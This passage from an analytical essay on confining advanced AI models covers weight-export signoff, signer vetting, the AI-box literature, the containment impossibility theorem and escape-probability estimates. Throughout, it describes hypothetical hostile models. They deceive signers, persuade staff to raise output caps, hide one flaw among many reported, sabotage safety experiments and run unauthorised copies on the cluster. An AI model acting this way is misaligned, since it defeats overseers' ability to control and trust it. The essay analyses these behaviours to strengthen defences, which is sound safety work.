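Giving signers separately prepared briefings should reduce shared errors, because a lie would have to fool more than one team, but the voting rule has to change as well. Suppose three of the five signers read one team's briefing, two read another team's, and each team has an independent 5% chance of being fooled and misleading its readers. Under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule, fooling the team that briefs three signers is enough, and the failure rate rises from 5.8% to about 7.1%. If the three approvals must include at least one signer from each group, the rate falls to about 3.1%. Two teams that both rely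 on the same model, or on the same engineer's explanation, would not be independent.

*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) recommends a second check on a separate secure computer to catch false displays like the one at Bybit. Signers would compare the transaction's fingerprint on that computer, byte by byte, with the one on their hardware device. This works well if different people wrote the software on the two machines. The check can confirm that signers are approving the program they meant to approve, but not that the program is safe.

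### Waiting periods, standard forms and refusal

A compulsory waiting period gives persuasion time to wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. No company could wait that long for each approval, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect disappears in a few days. The model could also repeat its argument during the wait.

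Waiting is probably more useful against deception, because it gives someone time to phone the destination, run the program in a test environment or ask a colleague who wasn't involved. A liar would try to avoid the delay by claiming an emergency. The company could prepare by letting staff shut things down immediately but always requiring the full wait before they export weights or raise the rate cap. A false emergency then wouldn't get the weights out, though the company might lose some work in a real one.

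Standard request types make it harder to write a convincing false request. Trail of Bits points out that Bybit's wallet allowed an operation that could alter the wallet's own program. If the wallet had accepted only simple transfers to approved addresses, it would have rejected the false request. An AI company could similarly limit export requests to a fixed form that names a version of the weights and a destination from a short list. Software could check these fields, leaving the signers to judge only the reason for the move.

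Code is much harder to standardise than exports, since every program is different. Strict forms for exports might therefore push a hostile model towards getting harmful code signed, so the company should probably assign its best reviewers to checking code.

Refusal can also be the default, so that signers would not need to give a reason for saying no and a request that nobody understood would expire. This makes persuasion harder, although the AI-box rules also let gatekeepers refuse without arguing, and some still gave in. It protects less against a convincing lie, because signers who see a transfer as routine have no doubts about it. If a stricter attitude halved each signer's error rate to 5%, the 3-of-5 rule would still fail about 5.1% of the time, almost entirely because of the shared lie.

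Signers would also refuse some honest requests. If each of five signers independently refused 30% of them, 16% would fail to get three approvals. Managers would then be tempted to press signers to approve requests, so signers' pay and promotion should not depend on the people who make the requests.

### Vetting the signers

A company can also choose key holders more carefully. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, it would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to the most capable models and critical systems. All employees would fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would recheck employees every 18 months at the lowest level and more often at higher ones.

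The obligations grow with the level. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth level must also report travel. Custodians, at the fifth level, accept intensive monitoring of how they use the most restricted systems. If warning signs appear, the company can suspend someone's access.

These measures should help against spies and people open to bribery, but Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need the government's help with vetting. A company can't simply get government clearances for its key-holders because, according to RAND, an applicant needs a government agency as a sponsor and an official need for classified information. It is also unclear how to vet foreign staff to the same standard, or how much monitoring the law allows in states such as California and Illinois.

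Vetting is much less effective against a model. According to the NIST guidance in the draft, some insider crimes often follow signs of trouble at work, such as conflicts with colleagues, but an honest employee whom a model has deceived would show none. A background check might also miss someone who believes the model deserves its freedom, because that person may have no debts, criminal record or suspicious contacts. A company could ask about such beliefs, but candidates could easily lie or change their minds after being hired.

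Martin and Mercer consider the risks from insiders hard to understand and manage, even when the insiders are ordinary employees and after many decades of experience. A company may therefore learn more, at least about deception, by testing signers with planted requests than by interviewing them again.

### When signers need an AI to understand the request

As programs get longer and AI models write more of them, signers may need an AI to explain what they are approving. That could make signoff safer on average. Suppose three of five signers must approve a program, and each has a 30% chance of missing a hidden flaw when reading difficult code alone. If there is also a 5% chance that the same lie deceives all five, about 20% of bad programs get through. If an AI assistant cut the individual misses to 5% but raised the chance of misleading everyone to 10%, about 10% would get through.

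Those figures hold only if the assistant's mistakes are honest. A hostile assistant could explain 1,000 programs correctly and lie about the one that mattered. By then its record would have given the signers good reason to trust it, which would make the lie more convincing.

The company should therefore not use the model it is trying to contain, or another copy of it. A less capable model might be more trustworthy but miss the flaw. An open-weight model from another developer could run inside the isolated network. It might have different blind spots, but the two models could share some if their developers trained on similar data.

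Letting the assistant raise objections without counting its approval would be safer. The signers would have to examine any line it flagged as suspicious before going ahead, and if it flagged nothing, they would still need their own reasons to approve. A hostile assistant could stay silent about a flaw, but the signers would be about as likely to catch it as they would without the assistant, provided they hadn't become less careful. The assistant could also raise so many false objections that people stopped reading them, so the company would have to track how often its warnings were right.

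## How much protection is left against a superintelligence

Aschenbrenner concedes that a superintelligence could probably get around most security, but still recommends the three defences because they add margin for error. This makes sense if a model goes through a stage when it is capable enough to try to escape but not to succeed. A failed attempt at that stage could warn the developer. But Aschenbrenner also expects AI to go rapidly from human level to vastly superhuman, so the stage could be short.

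### What writers on confinement expected

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), written long before any model could have tried to escape, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligence. He thought the protocol "might delay" the harm a superintelligence could do while people benefited from it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

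Even so, his rules were strict. He suggested limiting the AI to answering yes-or-no questions and never letting it out. In a set of slides, the programmer James Babcock lists a similar policy among the expensive strategies. He argues that an AI that can output only a few bits has no room to hide messages or tricks.

Babcock is right about large files. At ten yes-or-no answers a day, a model would take 4.4 billion years to send out 2 TB of weights. A 256-bit key would take only 26 days, though, and deceiving people could take only one bit. A single false "yes" about whether a new drug was safe could do a lot of harm if people acted on it.

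Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a looser arrangement in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an "oracle" that only answers questions. They found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach. An oracle might bribe or blackmail its operators, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose consequences eventually led to its release.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had a more modest aim in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They wanted a container for testing new systems, because a test can itself be dangerous if the system is as intelligent as the testers. They thought an air gap was not enough on its own and recommended several layers of defence, with lighter or heavier containment depending on the system. They were cautiously optimistic, perhaps because a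 container for testing has to hold only until the test is over.

Turchin (2021) similarly rated confinement as a poor solution by itself but thought it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. He modelled his layers of containment on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a 2018 critical review, objected that the language for describing containment was still too undeveloped for practical use. The objection was fair at the time, but the SL5 draft has since turned some of these ideas into requirements a builder could follow.

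These writers disagree less about whether containment could last forever than about how useful temporary containment is. There is even an argument that temporary containment could make things worse. If a failure is certain and a more powerful system would do more damage, then postponing the first failure makes it more damaging. This assumes that the developer learns nothing useful in the meantime. If researchers discover during the delay that a model is hostile, they can stop before building a more powerful one. The argument has some force if the company uses the delay only to build its next model.

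Competition also limits what a delay can achieve. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, a more reckless developer's AI would control the future instead. Their claim seems too certain, because a company with a long lead could use the time to test its model properly. But a year of confinement is worth much less if a rival is only three months behind.

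### The impossibility theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a much stronger claim, that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". Its proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

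Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm(R, D), that can take any program R with any input D and correctly determine whether running it would harm people. To show that no such checker exists, they construct a program with two steps:

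HaltHarm(T, I): run program T on input I, then run HarmHumans

T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone, but HarmHumans is certain to hurt someone. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if T halts, and harmless if T runs forever, since HarmHumans then never starts. A perfect checker could use this to determine whether T halts, for every T and every I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no perfect checker exists.

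This covers all programs, whereas a company wants to check one system. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to a single system by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that the world could supply any input, so checking the superintelligence would be as hard as checking every program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, disputes that a superintelligence must be unpredictable because no procedure can predict every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

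That suggestion doesn't fit current practice well, since developers routinely let models write and run code. It fits a Weight Enclave much better, because only signed code runs there. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI can't be contained, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that does as much as possible before it halts, and no general method can identify them all. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved that one of the hardest never halts. The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, then settled the five-state case.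 So people can answer particular questions that no general method covers. But the record-holding program had been known since 1989, and it took more than three decades to rule out its rivals, all of which are tiny compared with an AI model.

### What the theorem means for a physical barrier

The theorem concerns a filter that must let every harmless action through and stop every harmful one. An air gap instead blocks network traffic whatever the program behind it is doing, so nobody has to predict the program's behaviour. An outbound rate cap doesn't require prediction either, because it slows stolen weights and legitimate answers alike.

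The proof even relies on isolation, because HaltHarm is harmless while T runs only if an isolated machine cannot affect the outside world, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume. Real isolation is imperfect, but finding and measuring its flaws, such as a cable left plugged in, is an engineering task on which the halting problem has no bearing.

A real computer also has finite memory, so the strict theorem, which assumes unlimited memory, doesn't apply to it. In principle, one could run any program on it until the program either halted or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. For any useful machine, this would take far too long to help in practice.

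The theorem matters more for code review. Nobody can build a checker that accepts all harmless programs and rejects all harmful ones. A checker can reject everything it can't prove harmless, but it will also reject many useful programs. Formal verification works this way, which explains why RAND's designers keep their systems so small. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the approach could work for a superintelligence, since people would want it to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, which are too complex for such restrictions. Their doubt is reasonable when applied to verifying the model itself, but weaker when applied to verifying a few thousand lines of code that control the only way out.

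Alfonseca and colleagues take a more careful position than their title suggests. Their 2016 draft called "such containment" impossible, and the published version changed this to "total containment". The published version also allows for approximate solutions, which would leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A company could tolerate a small enough error rate. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what the theorem proves.

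### Three adversaries compared

How well the defences work varies considerably with the adversary. The grades below are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and they assume that the company has built each defence properly.

| Defence | Skilled criminal group | Top state operation | AI system beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Strong | Moderate; a determined state would probably get across | Strong against moving terabytes without human help, weak against short messages |
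| Outbound rate cap in hardware | Strong | Strong on the link, but a state could use disks instead | Strong on the link until somebody raises the cap |
| Hardware encryption | Strong | Moderate, because a state may tamper with chips or steal signing keys | Doubtful, because one flaw could be enough |
| Multi-party authorisation | Strong against one bribed or hacked employee | Moderate | Weak if the model can influence what the signers see |

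A criminal group would probably look for an easier target. It might bribe one employee or exploit a known flaw, but it would struggle to do several such things at once without anyone noticing. Even so, RAND's experts gave such groups too high a chance of getting into an air-gapped network for a company to rely on the air gap alone.

States have far more options. *Situational Awareness* says that state hackers have already infiltrated an air-gapped atomic weapons programme, and that they find dozens of zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) a year, which take seven years on average to detect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on China to manufacture key data-centre components, many of which could be compromised. All four defences together would make a state's operation slower and more expensive, and might well stop it, but a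 company would still need to look for intruders.

A superintelligence would be better than a state at finding flaws and misleading people, but it would still need human help with anything physical. Unless a state was helping it, it might therefore find a well-built room harder to breach than a state would, and the software inside easier.

The grades can't simply be multiplied, because that would assume the defences fail independently. If they did, four defences that each had a 50% chance of failing would all fail only about 6% of the time. But one very capable system would attack them all, and could use a success against one to weaken the next. If it took over the approval software, for example, it might get a false request signed and then use the signature to obtain the key.

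### How quickly the margin shrinks

A simple calculation shows what "margin for error" could mean. Suppose that each attempt to escape has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the model caught and shut down. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the model can try again. The chance that it escapes before anyone catches it is

1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

A more capable model would succeed more often and leave fewer traces. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of getting it caught, a model that keeps trying has a 10/12, or about 83%, chance of escaping before it is caught.

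A defence that halves the success rate of each attempt would cut the weaker model's chance of escaping from about 5% to 2.4%, but the stronger model's only from 83% to 71%. Improving detection helps more against a model that rarely gets caught. Raising the chance of catching each attempt from 2% to 20% would cut the stronger model's chance of escaping from 83% to 33%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Aschenbrenner and his critics can both be right. Security can protect well against a model that makes mistakes, but much less well against one that rarely makes any. The calculation also assumes that the company responds to a caught attempt. If it only fixed the particular hole and put the model back to work, the model could try again.

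### Limits that intelligence can't change

Some of the protection comes from arithmetic or physics and would hold against any adversary. If the only link out carries 16,000 bits per second, even a superintelligence can't send data over it any faster. A single share of a key under Shamir's scheme doesn't contain enough information to recover the key. Radio waves get weaker with distance, and data can't leave through a cable that was never installed.

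Each of these limits protects less than it seems to. The cap limits how many bits can leave, but nobody knows how far a superintelligence could compress the weights. A file that keeps most of the model's abilities must have some minimum size, but experiments so far give only a rough idea of what it is.

Even a machine that tried 10²⁴ keys a second would need about 10⁴⁵ years, on average, to guess a 256-bit encryption key, so a faster computer won't help. But nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no mathematical shortcut. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many talented people have tried and failed to break them. That is good evidence that humans can't break them, but weaker evidence that a far more capable system couldn't.

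Confidential computing, attestation and hypervisors depend on complicated products having no serious bugs. Researchers have repeatedly broken such products with cheap equipment or software alone. A superintelligence would presumably find flaws faster than the manufacturers could fix them. Signoff depends on human judgement, which a model can attack without finding any technical flaw.

| What the defence rests on | Examples | What could still undo it |
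|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or physics | The size of the weights, a hardware rate cap, distance, a missing cable | People changing the set-up, or a route nobody thought of |
| Mathematics that nobody has broken | Encryption, digital signatures | An undiscovered shortcut |
| Products without serious bugs | Attestation, protected memory, hypervisors | One overlooked flaw |
| Human judgement | Signoff, code review, inspection of disks | Deception, persuasion or fatigue |

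Even the strongest limits depend on the people who install and maintain the hardware, and those people are the weakest protection. A model that can't get past the cap could persuade somebody to raise it. One remedy is to make raising the cap a slow, conspicuous physical task. If it meant replacing a part in a locked room while two people watched, the model would need many more mistakes in a row than if it meant changing a number on a screen.

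### Where today's models stand

In the 2026 break-ins, models got into the systems of real organisations over the internet, which gives some indication of what today's models can do. To escape from an isolated cluster, a model would have to find the weights, obtain the key, get terabytes past the cap on outgoing data and set itself up on other computers. The break-ins involved only some of these steps, and no published account describes a model moving its own weights.

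Today's best models are probably better at hacking than a skilled criminal group but worse than a top state operation, and less capable than both at anything physical. That may soon change. If the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold over the two years a company might need to build an isolated cluster. Even if it doubled every eight months, it would grow eightfold. A company should therefore design the cluster for the models it expects to run there rather than the ones it has when construction starts.

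### When the model helps write its own security

Developers will want their best model to look for flaws in their defences. This clearly improves protection against criminals and states, because engineers can fix the flaws it finds before outsiders exploit them. How much it protects against the model itself depends on the model's honesty. A hostile model could report 99 flaws and keep the hundredth for its own use, and the long list would make its search look thorough to the company.

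A company that uses a model to audit its security can test the model by planting flaws and counting how many it reports. This would expose a lazy or incompetent auditor, but it would be less reliable against a model that could recognise the planted flaws, report all of them and stay silent about a real one.

A hostile model has even more freedom when it writes the code than when it audits it. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, so finding one proves little about the model's intentions. The model can also hide flaws more easily in long code, which is another reason for companies to keep the software around the weights short.

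The best remedy may be to ask the model for proofs as well as code. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a small program can check each step mechanically. The company then has to trust only the checker and the statement being proved, not the model. In their work on busy beavers, for example, the bbchallenge Collaboration and colleagues credit a contributor known only as mxdys with a proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Two other members reviewed the proof, and the group could rely on it without knowing who mxdys was.

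People would still have to check that the proof established the right property. A program could be proven to release no more than 16,000 bits per second through one output and still have a second output that the specification doesn't mention. Proofs about software also don't rule out a tampered chip. But reading a one-page specification is much more realistic for a person than reading 50,000 lines of code.

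A company could also use engineers and weaker models to finish the most important defences before it trains the model they are meant to contain, and rarely change them afterwards. The new model would then have had no part in the original design. Any mistakes in that design would remain, however, and each time an update was due the company would have to resist asking the new model for improvements.

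### Harm without escape

A model can do serious damage even if its weights never leave the building. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI that can't affect the world at all "safe, but useless". They ask readers to imagine an AI that talks only to a person called Alice, who uses its advice to build technology that no human could have invented. Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so she in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs. In their view, an AI that can affect the world enough to be useful is no longer safe.

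The example is convincing, but the conclusion seems too strong because some outputs are far easier to check than others. Software can check a mathematical proof, while a new virus-based medicine might have unexpected effects that appear only years later. Babcock's slides similarly rate outputs as safer if the AI produced them for a known purpose other than persuasion, and treat publishing them as much riskier than showing them to developers. A company that used a confined model only for easily checked work would lose much of the model's value but keep a good deal of the safety.

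Sabotaged research is a more immediate worry, since companies plan to use their protected models mainly for research. A hostile model could quietly weaken experiments meant to detect dishonesty in AI, or build a flaw into its successor. None of the three defences would detect this, but the company could independently repeat some of the work. If it repeated a random 5% of experiments, and each repetition reliably exposed any sabotage, a model that sabotaged 20 experiments would have a 64% chance of being caught, but a model that sabotaged only one would have a 5% chance. The company should therefore always repeat the experiments that its most important decisions depend on.

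The model might also use the cluster's computers for its own purposes. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights. If it controlled 1% of a 100,000-accelerator cluster, it could run up to 40 unauthorised copies of itself, with no logs that anyone would think to read. An air gap wouldn't prevent this, because the copies never leave the cluster. Encryption might help if the key server recorded every machine that received a key and somebody compared that record with the list of approved jobs. The company could also compare each accelerator's electricity use with the work it was supposed to be doing. Both checks should run on equipment the model doesn't control.

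Leaks of ideas are much harder to stop than leaks of weights, though they wouldn't let the model itself escape. A ten-page description of a new training method takes up about 30 kB, roughly 67 million times less than a 2 TB model. It would pass through a link capped at 16,000 bits per second in 15 seconds, and a single blinking light could send it in four minutes. A researcher could also remember it.

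However, it could shorten the developer's lead over its rivals, leaving less time to test the model carefully. A company could preserve more of that time by keeping its most valuable methods inside the enclave and letting only results out. Researchers would find that frustrating, because they couldn't discuss those methods with most of their colleagues.
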